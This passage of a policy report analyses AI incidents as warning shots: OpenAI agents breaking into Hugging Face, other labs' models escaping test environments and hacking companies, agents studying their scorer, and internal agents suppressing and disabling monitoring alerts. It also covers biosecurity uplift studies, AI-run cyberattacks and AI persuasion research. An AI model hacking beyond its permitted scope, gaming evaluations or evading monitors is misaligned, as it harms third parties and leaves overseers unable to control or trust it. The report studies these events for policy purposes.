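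In New York, the break-in revived a dispute over an existing law, the RAISE Act. Alex Bores, the state legislator who sponsored it, complained that lobbying by OpenAI and others had weakened the final version so much that companies could hide events like this one, Booth reports.

### More disclosures

Several similar incidents came to light over the next two months. The table draws on Ortutay (2026), *A timeline of developments in AI safety*.

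| Made public | Company | What its models did | How it came out |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 30 | Anthropic | Hacked three organisations during tests | The company reviewed more than 141,000 test runs |
| August 5 | Meta | Reached the internet during a test and hacked a company | The company disclosed it |
| September 18 | Google | Hacked three companies in May | *The Wall Street Journal* made inquiries |
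| September 24 | OpenAI | Entered an Australian health-statistics portal on June 18 | Australia's prime minister announced it |
| September 25 | OpenAI | Used several US government websites in unexpected ways | The company reviewed its agents' activity |
| September 25 | Apparently OpenAI | Tried and failed to hack a US Education Department website | Transluce, a research lab, found it |

The Google and Australian incidents happened before the attack on Hugging Face, so the apparent outbreak is probably the result of people looking harder from July. In half of these cases, the public learned of the incident because of a journalist, a foreign government or an outside laboratory. Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, complained that OpenAI had taken too long to reveal its agent's visit, although the portal held only aggregate data and the agent had reached no personal information.

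The incidents are not independent evidence. Irregular, a security startup, was running the tests in which Google's and Meta's models escaped, and its spokesperson said Meta's case involved the same test-environment problem that Anthropic had disclosed a week earlier. The announcements from Google, Meta and Anthropic may therefore be better evidence about one contractor's setup than about three families of models. Anthropic's models were also working through a fictional scenario in which they had to break into another machine to find a secret. They may have mistaken real computers for part of the scenario, whereas some of OpenAI's agents had written down that Hugging Face was out of bounds.

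METR wanted companies to treat such cases more like air accidents. According to The Decoder, it proposed that they log every incident and investigate the worst ones in depth, ideally with independent researchers, to find out the model's motives and how training produced them. METR had already documented dozens of incidents across all the major AI companies. Without a common log, nobody can tell whether incidents are becoming more frequent or only better known.

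### State attorneys general and the courts

State attorneys general moved quickly, partly because they could use existing consumer-protection and privacy laws. On August 3, fifteen of them, all Republicans, sent OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, a letter led by the Iowa Attorney General (2026). They told OpenAI to preserve eleven categories of records and protect employees who reported wrongdoing. They also asked it to stop running tests that prompt its models to attempt advanced hacking until it could show it was able to run them safely.

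Stopping the tests is a doubtful remedy, because developers run them to learn how dangerous a model is before releasing it. A company that stopped testing would have fewer escapes but would know less about the models it sold. The attorneys general seem to have recognized this, since they asked for a pause that OpenAI could end by proving itself competent.

Their letter also repeated the early account that the agents were trying to steal an answer key. Three weeks later, METR's investigators found that the agents were mostly trying to understand the scorer. The mistake makes little difference to OpenAI's legal position, but it may matter to anyone deciding how worried to be, because a model that studies how it will be judged could be harder to test than one that copies answers.

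The coalition described the break-in as both a company's negligence and an AI going rogue. In the Iowa Attorney General's *Attorney General Brenna Bird Leads Coalition Demanding Transparency from OpenAI* (2026), Bird blamed OpenAI for managing the test badly and also said that "the AI weaponized itself". Alabama's attorney general, who had signed the coalition's letter, subpoenaed OpenAI on August 24, according to Gold's *OpenAI subpoenaed by Alabama attorney general over Hugging Face hack* (2026).

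On September 29, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, a public interest law group, sued OpenAI. Its central argument is that "OpenAI is responsible for the conduct of its agents" (Lotz, 2026, *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*). The group wants a court to stop the agents from hacking again. OpenAI said the case had no merit (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again*).

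California took longer to act but went furthest. Its attorney general, Rob Bonta, a Democrat, opened an investigation in September and subpoenaed OpenAI on October 1, according to Duball's *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*. By then the inquiry covered a series of incidents, according to CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*. There had also been reports that the Federal Trade Commission was investigating OpenAI and other developers.

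Bonta sued OpenAI on November 16, alleging that it misled the public about safety and knowingly developed advanced models without the safeguards they needed. He wants a judge to order changes to OpenAI's practices and make it give up any profits from the risky models (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*).

Bonta's main legal argument is that OpenAI's conduct is a public nuisance, an unreasonable interference with rights the whole community shares. States have used the same doctrine against makers of lead paint and opioids. It suits a near miss because the state does not need to find an injured customer and add up the losses. But lead paint and opioids had already harmed many people, while most of the harm Bonta describes is still only a possibility, so a court could decide that the risk alone is not enough.

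Bonta's complaint also takes a side in the argument about what happened. In passages quoted in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026), he dismisses talk of rogue AI as "science fiction fantasies" and calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment. This view is close to Khlaaf's, and it helps a prosecutor because a company can hardly be blamed for something nobody could have predicted. Yet Bonta also warns that almost anything connected to the internet could be at risk in "a future loss-of-control event". The two claims support the same legal case, since leaving models unwatched is more negligent if they are known to escape.

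OpenAI replied that the lawsuit singled it out over a problem that every major AI lab had identified. The list of disclosures partly supports this, but the reply is a weaker defence against the accusation that OpenAI obstructed the state's inquiry. Bonta says the company answered his subpoenas with blog posts, other public information and a few dozen redacted messages.

Some of the evidence in Bonta's case comes from OpenAI's own publications, including an October report that agents working inside the company had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and switch monitoring off. A rival's lawyers might conclude that it is safer to publish less. METR's team had worried about the same effect when it edited its report. Bonta would presumably answer that OpenAI disclosed too little, and that a subpoena doesn't depend on goodwill. Both points are fair, and they are a reason to make reporting compulsory,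 so that companies that disclose problems are not more exposed to criticism than companies that hide them.

### Pauses and a resignation

OpenAI changed its practices before any court or legislature required it to. It locked away the prototype, moved staff to security and safety work, and paused reinforcement learning (training in which models learn from rewards) on the newest models it intended to release. Its largest planned run was still on hold in late August. OpenAI also extended monitoring to the kinds of tests that had gone wrong. Staff must now pause any activity that triggers one of the most severe alerts unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

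A second round of caution followed in September. On September 26, the day after disclosing its agents' activity on government websites, OpenAI announced a pause in training its most advanced models. Two days later it delayed the release of a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because its researchers had raised safety concerns. The delay was not long by the standards of other industries, and by early December OpenAI had released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra.

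These pauses probably hurt OpenAI more than anything a government had imposed on it by then. They also fit the exception in Tan's model of an AI race, in which an incident slows the company that caused it but may speed up its competitors. Since the pauses were voluntary, OpenAI alone could decide when it had learned enough to resume.

Also in September, the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and warned that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. Public attention to AI risk surged afterwards, according to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN #81* (2026). This is some evidence against a purely event-driven view of politics, because a resignation causes no damage and reveals no new behaviour by a model. It does give reporters a person to interview, whereas the break-in mainly involved about 700 software agents.

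### The White House Accord and Congress

Congress held hearings on the break-in. METR testified that many frontier companies rely mainly on other AI systems to watch models under test, or on written instructions to restrain them, as Johnson notes.

The White House chose a voluntary agreement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and AI companies signed on September 29, ten weeks after OpenAI's disclosure. The administration uses "super intelligence" to mean all AI. Firm dates were added to the accord only later. According to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026), the White House said on December 3 that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by January 31, 2027.

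On that schedule, the companies will hire their auditors a month before the minimum standards are settled. Hiring early gives auditors time to learn how a company works, but whether the audits are useful will depend on the standards. For example, an auditor who checked products only before release could have missed the Hugging Face break-in.

Members of Congress had put forward three major proposals by December 4, and none was law. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) describes what they have in common. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws. They differ in how much they would require of companies:

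- The FRONTIER Act, from Representative Lori Trahan, sets no binding federal safety standards.
- The MONITOR Act, from Senator Adam Schiff, would require the government's approval before a company releases an advanced model.
- The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would put government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. It would also let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow.

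The model mainly responsible for the break-in was a prototype that OpenAI never intended to release, so a rule that applied only at release would not have covered it. Of these proposals, the SAFE AI Act fits the event best. Under it, evaluators inside the company might have noticed the unmonitored tests, and Hugging Face would have had a clear claim for its losses. But most of the act's measures would not take effect until 18 months after it passed. If one of OpenAI's models escaped in the first month, the response would depend on much the same state law and company policy as in July.

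Trahan's bill revises an earlier one, which fits Kingdon's observation that policy windows favour people who already have a draft. The federal response so far has been mainly promises and proposals, and nobody yet knows which will outlast the public's attention.

### What the public thought

Before the break-in, many Americans were worried about AI but few treated it as a priority. In a May and June 2026 poll by the online magazine The Argument, 27 percent of respondents thought AI was likely to cause human extinction, but only 6 percent ranked AI among their top two issues. More than three-quarters of those who thought extinction was likely must therefore have ranked at least two other issues above AI.

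That has ordinary explanations, though it may seem irrational. People might regard extinction as likely but far off, or doubt that a politician could prevent it. Some may have agreed with an alarming statement because an interviewer offered it, without having thought about it before. A new subject like AI is also less likely to be named when people are asked for their top issues, since they have to choose it over prices, health care and immigration. Their answers to that question are a better guide to what a member of Congress will hear about from voters.

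The Existential Risk Observatory, a Dutch group that campaigns for attention to extinction risks, found that its measure of public awareness of the danger from AI rose from 24 percent before the break-in to 34 percent after it. Its sample had only 300 people. If each round was that size and drew people at random, the margin of error on the increase would be about 7 points, so awareness probably rose, but the true increase could be as small as 3 points or as large as 17. A campaign group's poll also deserves more caution than one from a pollster with no stake in the result.

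A before-and-after comparison also can't isolate the effect of the break-in, because the public may have heard about other companies' agents, lawsuits, Coxon's warning or a new chatbot between the two rounds. The break-in's direct effect was probably limited, since most participants in Engagious's August dial tests had not heard of it. It could still influence people later through officials and journalists.

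A cheap experiment would give a clearer answer. A pollster could give a random half of its sample a short factual account of the break-in and the other half an account of an ordinary cyberattack, then ask both groups to rank AI against other issues. Comparing the answers would show how knowing about the break-in affects people's priorities. The pollster would need to ask a separate question to find out how many people already knew about it.

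### What the break-in caused

Some responses clearly came from the break-in, because the people behind them cited it. The letter from fifteen states was almost entirely about it, and Alabama's subpoena and the private lawsuit would make little sense without it. OpenAI's first training pause and METR's investigation were also responses to the break-in.

The break-in affected OpenAI's September decisions less directly. The company announced its second pause after reviewing what its agents had done on other organisations' websites, and it delayed Astra because of concerns about the new model. The break-in probably contributed by prompting the review and making managers more willing to listen to worried researchers. But if the review had found nothing, OpenAI might not have paused a second time.

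The Accord is even harder to explain. In the week before the signing, Albanese revealed the Australian incident, and OpenAI disclosed its agents' use of US government websites, halted training and then delayed a release. Coxon had resigned the same month. The administration had also shown it was willing to act on AI before any of this, when it restricted foreign access to two Anthropic models in June. The break-in could plausibly have been only a minor factor in the Accord.

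One Senate bill was reportedly prompted largely by Coxon's resignation, even though senators had known about the Hugging Face attack for weeks. This is the best evidence from Congress about the attack's influence, and it is a reason to be cautious about attributing every AI proposal of late 2026 to the attack.

The two events may also have reinforced each other. Coxon's warning probably sounded more plausible to people who had spent the summer reading about escaped agents, and the resignation brought attention back to the escapes when it might have been fading. Suppose, for illustration, that the chance of a serious Senate bill in 2026 was 10 percent with neither event, 30 percent with either one alone and 70 percent with both. Removing either event lowers the chance by 40 points, but together they raised it by only 60. The separate effects add up to 80 points, more than the combined effect,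 so there is no correct way to divide the credit between the events, however good the evidence becomes.

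## Biological and cyber incidents as warnings

People who expect a disaster to make governments take AI seriously often have a pandemic in mind. On the eight criteria for an effective warning shot, a deadly outbreak scores well for shock, because it would be frightening and hard to ignore, but badly for attribution and backlash. Cyberattacks have almost the opposite profile. Victims can often find out how the attackers got in, but attacks are so common that most people soon forget them.

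### Outbreaks with disputed origins

A deliberate outbreak can pass for a natural one. In September and October 1984, 751 people in and around The Dalles, Oregon, caught salmonella after eating at local restaurants. Health officials blamed poor hygiene among kitchen staff. A year later the leader of a nearby religious commune accused some of his followers of causing the outbreak, and investigators found a matching strain in the commune's laboratory. Governments can also hide the cause of an accident. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a Soviet military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed tainted meat, and Russia's president admitted the military's role only in 1992.

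The origin of COVID-19 is still disputed. In January 2025 the CIA said, with low confidence, that a laboratory origin was more likely than a natural one, but other US agencies leaned towards a natural origin. Historians have not settled where the 1918 influenza pandemic began either.

If someone used AI to cause an outbreak, investigators would have to trace its origin, show that a person made or released the pathogen, identify that person, and show that they would have failed, or done less harm, without the AI model. The pathogen's genome might show that someone had engineered it, but probably not whether AI made the outbreak possible or worse.

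AI companies' records could fill some of that gap, but probably not all. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes five cases in which scientists used its Claude models for research that could help with either weapons or medicine. One project concerned chikungunya, a mosquito-borne virus that already circulates naturally, so a deliberate release would be hard to tell from an ordinary outbreak. The scientists used Claude through a platform that relied on a service that stores no conversations. When Claude refused a request, the platform sent it to another company's model. If an outbreak had followed, no single company would have had the whole record. Someone running an open-weight model at home would leave no record with any company.

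Even a complete record may not show how much the AI mattered. Another researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude about how bird flu adapts to mammals. After examining the messages, Anthropic judged that the help was mostly clerical. This is plausible, since the researcher used some of its weakest models, but the company has an obvious interest in reaching that conclusion. Anthropic also did not claim that any of the scientists meant harm. News coverage was less cautious. In *Anthropic says it blocked possible attempts to use AI to develop bioweapons*, McPhillips wrote for CNN that the company had found about 35 research efforts with potentially concerning activity, though Anthropic had described most of them as ordinary civilian science.

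Attribution is much easier when investigators can read the culprit's chat history. In January 2025 a man blew up a Tesla Cybertruck outside a hotel in Las Vegas, and within a week the police announced that he had asked ChatGPT about explosives. OpenAI replied that the chatbot had given him only information that was already public. It was therefore still debatable whether AI had made any difference, although his use of it was undisputed.

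### Preparedness, with or without AI

After an outbreak, governments want vaccines, tests and earlier detection, and AI can help with all three. In Portside's *What AI Can and Cannot Do in Biosecurity* (2026), the epidemiologist Katelyn Jetelina says AI is already changing how public health agencies watch for outbreaks. A pandemic that AI helped to cause could therefore increase demand for AI, especially if nobody had proved the connection.

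Preparedness is still a good response to the danger of another pandemic, because protections such as masks work equally well whether or not a chatbot helped the person who released the virus. But preparedness does little to make AI models themselves safer.

*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026) describes companies that make DNA to order as a natural place for a safeguard, because a design on a computer is harmless until somebody turns it into a physical molecule. A government could require these companies to screen their orders and customers without first proving that AI contributed to any outbreak. The screening would need regular updates, since AI-designed sequences can look different from the known hazards that existing systems search for.

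Much currently depends on what companies choose to do. Gounder (2026), in *Anthropic report*, points out that Anthropic blocked the five research projects voluntarily, with no legal guardrails in place. The blocks were also imperfect, since the operator of the chikungunya researchers' platform returned within days of losing its accounts.

### The anthrax letters

One small biological attack changed policy quickly. A week after September 11, 2001, someone began posting letters containing anthrax spores to American news organisations, and later to two senators. At least 22 people caught anthrax and five died. Doctors missed or misdiagnosed the earliest cases, according to the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point. At least 30,000 people needed preventive antibiotics, and spores leaked into scores of buildings.

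The United States responded with new laws and a great deal of money:

- In June 2002 a bioterrorism law provided $4.6 billion for purposes such as stockpiling medicines, the Council on Foreign Relations reports. It also made laboratories register their most dangerous pathogens.
- In January 2003 the government began fitting air-quality stations around the country with equipment to detect germs such as anthrax within 24 hours.
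- In 2003 Congress raised biodefence funding at the National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases by $1.5 billion, according to Government Executive's *After 9/11, anthrax attacks seemed too natural* (2011).
- In 2004 the Project BioShield Act set aside $5.6 billion over ten years to buy new vaccines and drugs.

The Combating Terrorism Center put total biodefence spending in the years after the anthrax attacks at about $60 billion. The letters killed five people, but in Slovic's terms they had enormous signal potential because they persuaded the government that the next attack could kill thousands.

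Congress could legislate before investigators found the culprit. Notes inside the letters mentioned anthrax, so it was soon obvious that the outbreak was deliberate. The FBI took nearly seven years to trace the spores to a flask kept by Bruce Ivins, a US Army biodefence researcher. Congress had paid for vaccines long before then, because the case for them required only that somebody was able and willing to spread anthrax. The case for a law restricting AI models would also depend on linking the attack to a model, and an attacker is unlikely to reveal that link.

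Timing may also explain much of the letters' influence. They arrived while Americans were expecting another terrorist attack, and they reached the Senate. Funding to counter bioterrorism had already been rising before September 11. The 1984 salmonella attack sickened far more people but killed none, and it brought no comparable response.

The rapid spending was not always effective. Claims Journal's *D.C. Struggles to Ensure Public Spending is Helping U.S. Prepare for Bioterrorism* (2007) reported that, more than five years after the attacks, the government could not show how $5 billion in grants to public health departments had improved readiness. A plan to vaccinate some ten million health, emergency and military workers against smallpox reached only about 40,000 civilians. In 2005, more than 750 scientists complained in an open letter that biodefence was taking money from diseases that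 mattered more to public health.

Scientific American's *Postal Anthrax Aftermath* reports a harsher criticism, that the spending did more harm than good. A reasonable argument for this is that the money gave many more researchers access to dangerous pathogens, and the FBI's only suspect, Bruce Ivins, was a researcher. According to The Hill, the FBI speculated that he wanted to attract funding for his own work, and if the FBI was right, the attack achieved that purpose. Ivins killed himself before he could stand trial, and some scientists still doubt that he was guilty.

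Such a large response is unusual. *OSINT BioGovernance Tool*, by Klycheva, James and colleagues, examined 21 biosecurity events between 1967 and 2026 and concluded that most led only to an investigation or expert review, and very few to binding rules that a government enforced. The finding is only suggestive, since the team did the work for a weekend hackathon, had little biosecurity experience and used Claude to help estimate scores. It does agree with research on crises and reform in other fields.

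### What current models add

The likelihood of an AI-assisted attack depends on uplift, the extra ability to do harm that a model gives a person. Measuring uplift requires a comparison group without access to the model, because people can already find a lot of information about biology online.

Early studies found little evidence that chatbots help people plan biological attacks. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) recounts an exercise in which the RAND Corporation asked 15 teams to plan such attacks. Teams with a 2023 chatbot produced plans no more workable than those of teams with only the internet. OpenAI ran a study of GPT-4 with 100 people and found at most a mild improvement, which could have been due to chance.

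The largest laboratory trial took place in summer 2025. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks to complete tasks that together resembled the process of making a virus. Half could use leading AI models with safety filters switched off, and half had only the internet. Four of the 77 people with AI completed the core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it. Both groups rated YouTube more useful than any single AI model.

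That result is weaker evidence of safety than it sounds, because so few people finished that the trial had only about a one-in-three chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. People with AI also got further through most of the steps. When Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks, their best estimate was that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. This is consistent with a modest benefit or none, but makes a very large one unlikely for those models and users.

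*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, November 2026), by a second team, examined participants' chats and notebooks for one of the harder tasks to find out why AI had helped so little. The original analysis had counted 56 people in the AI group as choosing the right materials. Only 12 of them succeeded, so clumsy laboratory work seemed to be the main obstacle. The new analysis found that just 29 had tried a plan that could work, which made their success rate 41 percent (12 of 29) rather than 21 percent (12 of 56). Many of the others had followed bad advice from the AI, of a kind that 2026 models no longer give. The people who chose a sound plan may have been more able to begin with, so 41 percent could be too optimistic for everyone else, but better advice would probably still have helped.

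AI makes a bigger difference to work done on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), novices answered about 5 percent of questions correctly without AI and more than 17 percent with it, an increase of about three and a half times. The paper reports a 4.16-fold gain in accuracy, but that figure is an odds ratio. On one long-form virology test, AI made no clear difference.

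Biologists disagree about how much an attacker's lack of laboratory experience protects the public. Chan and colleagues regard hands-on skill as a substantial barrier. *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier* (Jia, Bostock and Mak, 2026) argues that the simplest forms of misuse need only basic laboratory skills, so governments should not rely on attackers lacking skill. The salmonella attack in Oregon partly supports this argument, but causing a pandemic is far harder than contaminating a salad bar.

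Developers' own assessments have become more worrying. Anthropic judged that its Mythos 5 model, without safeguards, could "significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". It said the later Mythos 5.1 could meaningfully help someone with basic technical training to make a known weapon. It also concluded, though not with certainty, that the model could not replace the rare experts needed to develop a new one. MCNAIR reviewed the public evidence and found that this second conclusion rested mostly on human testers, who thought the model's judgement and ideas fell short of an expert's. Other developers have less evidence. Reflection ran a small trial of its Beam model in which novices wrote plans but did no laboratory work, and *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) reports that the results were not statistically significant.

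Together, these studies suggest that 2026 models help considerably with planning and analysis, and probably help novices in the laboratory more than the 2025 trial found. Measuring how much more would require a large trial of newer models. Turner (2026) cautions in *AI Biosecurity Benchmarks and Real-World Risk* that scores on biology tests are far from an estimate of real-world risk, because the tests don't measure whether anyone wants to carry out an attack and can obtain the materials.

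A large trial could also be a better warning than an outbreak. If novices with AI completed the harmless stand-in tasks five times as often as novices without it, researchers could attribute the difference to AI without having to find a culprit or subpoena a company's logs.

### Two power cuts and a pipeline

Several cyberattacks have already tested what makes people respond. In December 2015 hackers broke into three Ukrainian electricity companies and cut off power to about 230,000 people for a few hours. A year later they briefly knocked out a substation near Kyiv with malware meant to do longer-lasting damage. In 2020 the US Justice Department charged six Russian military intelligence officers over these and other attacks. Security specialists studied both blackouts closely, but few other people outside Ukraine took much notice.

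In May 2021 a criminal group locked computers at Colonial Pipeline, which carried nearly half of the fuel used on the US East Coast. The hackers reached billing systems but not the pipeline's controls, and caused no physical damage. The company shut the pipeline as a precaution and paid a ransom of $4.4 million. It restarted the pipeline about five days later, but by then drivers had queued for hours and emptied thousands of petrol stations, partly through panic buying.

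The federal government relaxed limits on tanker drivers' working hours within two days of the attack, and President Biden signed an executive order on cybersecurity within a week. Before the end of the month, the Transportation Security Administration issued its first mandatory cybersecurity rules for pipelines. Ten months after the attack, Congress passed a law that would require operators of critical infrastructure to report serious incidents within 72 hours, once regulators had worked out the details.

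The Ukrainian attacks were more important as evidence because they showed that hackers could turn off a city's electricity, while the attack on Colonial Pipeline used a familiar form of extortion. But the Colonial attack interrupted the daily lives of millions of American voters for days, and Ukraine's blackouts were short and far away. The US government was also unusually well prepared to respond. Officials had been drafting the executive order since a Russian espionage campaign was discovered in late 2020, and the transport agency already had the power to regulate pipelines.

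If that comparison is a guide, a sophisticated AI-run attack on a foreign power station may have less political effect than a crude one that stops people in a rich country from buying petrol.

### AI-run attacks since 2025

In November 2025, Anthropic disclosed a Chinese espionage campaign that was a new kind of attack because Claude did most of the work. The hackers used Claude against about 30 organisations by presenting the attacks as legitimate security testing. Claude made mistakes, such as reporting stolen passwords that did not work. Anthropic could confidently attribute the campaign to AI because the hackers used its own service.

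Within a year this method had "proliferated across every class of actors" that Anthropic investigated, from state agencies to individuals, according to the company's September 2026 report. One Russian espionage group built a system that checked whether security products had detected its malware and, if so, rewrote it until it went undetected. A criminal used one stolen access token to take full control of a company's cloud systems in about three hours. Anthropic found none of this hacking on its strongest models, Fable and Mythos.

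Anthropic also analysed 832 accounts that it had banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. About two-thirds had used AI to produce offensive tools such as malware, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026). Anthropic concluded that the most dangerous attackers now stand out for how well they organise AI systems to do the work, rather than for their technical skill. These are only the attackers whom one company caught, so they can't show how common such attacks are overall.

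In November, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) also reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) explains that attackers were combining freely available hacking frameworks with cheap open models or illegally resold access to commercial ones. One such framework, Artex, was reportedly used to breach the European Commission in October.

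Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (2026) says Japan's privacy regulator received 830 reports of breaches by unauthorised access in the first 16 days of October. In the spring it had received fewer than 200 a month, so the daily rate had risen at least sevenfold. Investigators think AI was involved in many of these breaches, though one breach at a shared supplier could have produced many reports. On December 5 the FBI warned that AI-enabled campaigns had been targeting critical infrastructure around the world since at least October, according to Newsweek's *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks* (2026).

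None of this had produced anything like the petrol queues of 2021. The way officials describe the problem may partly explain this. The NCSC stressed that the attackers were exploiting old weaknesses and that good security practice would prevent nearly everything it had seen. This is useful advice, but it makes the attacks sound as familiar as the train crash in Slovic's example. The agency's other warnings have been more alarming. For example, NCSC's *Cyber chief* (2026) predicts AI-powered attacks on critical infrastructure within two years.

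The largest theft of the autumn also left AI's role unclear. In late October hackers stole about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance, and the FBI blamed North Korea, as The Record reported in November. Binance's investigators said the hackers spent months preparing, which included sham job interviews and hijacking one of the company's AI tools. The security executive Ori Segal told The Jerusalem Post that this tool was the only new element and the other steps needed no AI.

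Given Segal's point, the theft is weak evidence that AI makes hackers more capable, but good evidence that a company takes a risk when it gives an AI tool access to valuable systems. Many people will draw neither lesson, because the theft fitted a pattern they already knew. The FBI had blamed the same North Korean group for stealing about $1.5 billion from another exchange, Bybit, in February 2025, though the Binance theft was four times as large.

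### Outages without an attacker

Between November 11 and 17, 2026, failures hit Microsoft 365, JPMorgan Chase, Apple and the US National Security Agency. A network fault at the Federal Aviation Administration caused the longest nationwide grounding of flights in 25 years. The Associated Press reported in *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (2026) that the outages drew attention to AI. But the government and the companies said there was no evidence that the outages were connected or that a cyberattack had caused them, and Microsoft said AI did not cause its outage.

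The outages were sudden and disrupted ordinary life, unlike the autumn breaches. If people had kept believing that AI was attacking the country, the outages might have had more political effect than any real AI-run attack of 2026. A law passed because of that belief might still have been sensible, but its supporters would have been open to criticism once the true causes came out.

AI was indirectly connected to at least one failure. It is finding software flaws so quickly that organisations have to install fixes in a hurry, and a hurried fix can break something. The US director of national intelligence attributed the National Security Agency's outage to this kind of patching. The NCSC had foreseen the strain and, The Record reported, advised organisations to prepare for a "patch wave". On this evidence, defensive work partly caused the outages.

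### When defence is a good answer

After each AI-run attack, AI companies reply that defenders need the same models. Anthropic made this argument when it disclosed the 2025 campaign. The argument is a strong one, because once attackers have a capability, denying it to hospitals and banks only leaves them worse off. *Harnessing frontier AI for cyber defence*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), describes how defenders can use AI to strengthen their systems and detect threats. Defenders are also seeing results. The developers of the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system that runs most of the world's servers, fixed more than a thousand flaws in a single month, according to Martin (2026) in *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*.

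But finding a flaw helps only those who install the fix in time. Suppose attackers once took 30 days to exploit a newly announced flaw, and a hospital patched it in 20, with ten days to spare. If AI cuts the attackers' time to one day and the hospital's to five, the hospital is exposed for four days, even though it patches much faster than before. David Chismon, a chief technology officer at the NCSC, thinks AI will help attackers more than defenders in the short term, because autonomous defences are not yet reliable enough.

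The argument for defence is therefore strongest when attackers already have a comparable model and defenders can act on what their own model finds, as big software companies usually can. A small water utility with old equipment and no security staff usually can't, and it may gain more from a paid engineer than from a better model. Most of the attacks seen in late 2026 exploited basic weaknesses, so much of the protection people needed that autumn did not require frontier AI.

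The argument is much weaker as a reason to develop the next, more capable model. If neither side has that model yet, defenders don't need it to catch up. A company can reply that a rival will build it anyway, which may be true, but that is an argument about competition. The defensive argument also doesn't address loss of control. Better defences might have stopped the agents that broke into Hugging Face, but those agents came from a company testing its own models.

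Defence is harder in biology because a vaccine cannot be distributed as quickly as a software update. Moderna designed its COVID-19 vaccine within days of receiving the virus's genome in January 2020, but American regulators did not authorise it until December. Trials and manufacturing took most of the intervening time, so an AI that designed the vaccine in an hour would have saved very little. AI could still shorten those later stages or detect an outbreak sooner. Until it does, the argument for giving everyone a powerful biology model because it also helps defenders is weak. Offering the model only to researchers whose identity and purpose a company has checked, as Anthropic proposes, would preserve most of the medical benefit.

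### The two domains compared

| | Biological incident | Cyber incident |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | Doctors notice a large outbreak, but may not realise that someone caused it | Victims notice disruption quickly, but spying and theft can stay hidden for months |
| Attribution | The origin may stay disputed for years, and AI's part may leave no trace | Investigators can often name a group, and AI companies may hold logs, but AI's share of the work can be unclear |
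| Suddenness | Cases build up over weeks before daily life changes | A blackout or fuel shortage is immediate, but a rise in breaches is gradual |
| Habituation | Low at first, because deliberate outbreaks are rare, though people tire of a long pandemic | High, because attacks are constant and most victims recover |
| Likely response | Vaccines, stockpiles and surveillance, often using AI | Faster patching, reporting rules and defensive AI |

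Cyberattacks are frequent enough for a government to count, an advantage the table leaves out. The government can learn from a rising total even when no single attack is shocking. Japan's regulator, for example, could see without a catastrophe that something had changed in October. Deliberate outbreaks are too rare to count in this way, so a government that wants early warning of AI-assisted ones will have to pay for laboratory trials.

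## Gradual harms to shared knowledge

An outbreak or a blackout happens at a particular time. AI could also do serious damage gradually, by weakening collective epistemics, which means a society's shared ability to find out what is true and agree on it well enough to act. *AI Epistemic Risks* (Yang, Casper and colleagues, 2026) describes three main ways this could happen: AI can persuade and manipulate people, people can rely on it for thinking they used to do themselves, and people and AI systems can learn from each other's output until both draw on a narrower range of ideas.

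The group has 30 members, including several who ran the experiments described below. The group expects these processes to reinforce one another, though it thinks AI could greatly improve public knowledge if companies and institutions designed for that. Researchers have measured persuasion much better than the other two processes, and nobody has measured their combined effect on a whole society.

### Persuasion

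In the largest study, run between December 2024 and May 2025, 76,977 British adults discussed politics with AI models instructed to persuade them. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) tested 19 models on 707 issues. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. On average, the models moved them 9.4 points further than a control group. The researchers estimated that the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions would move people 15.9 points.

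The models persuaded people mainly by giving them a lot of information. Models told to use facts and evidence were 27 percent more persuasive than models told only to be as persuasive as possible, while tailoring arguments to the individual added less than a point. But what made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. When one version of OpenAI's GPT-4o was told to use facts, only 62 percent of its claims were accurate, compared with 78 percent under other instructions. Lying does not seem to have made it more persuasive, since a different model told to invent evidence was no more persuasive than usual. Accuracy may have fallen because a model that has to produce more facts runs out of true ones.

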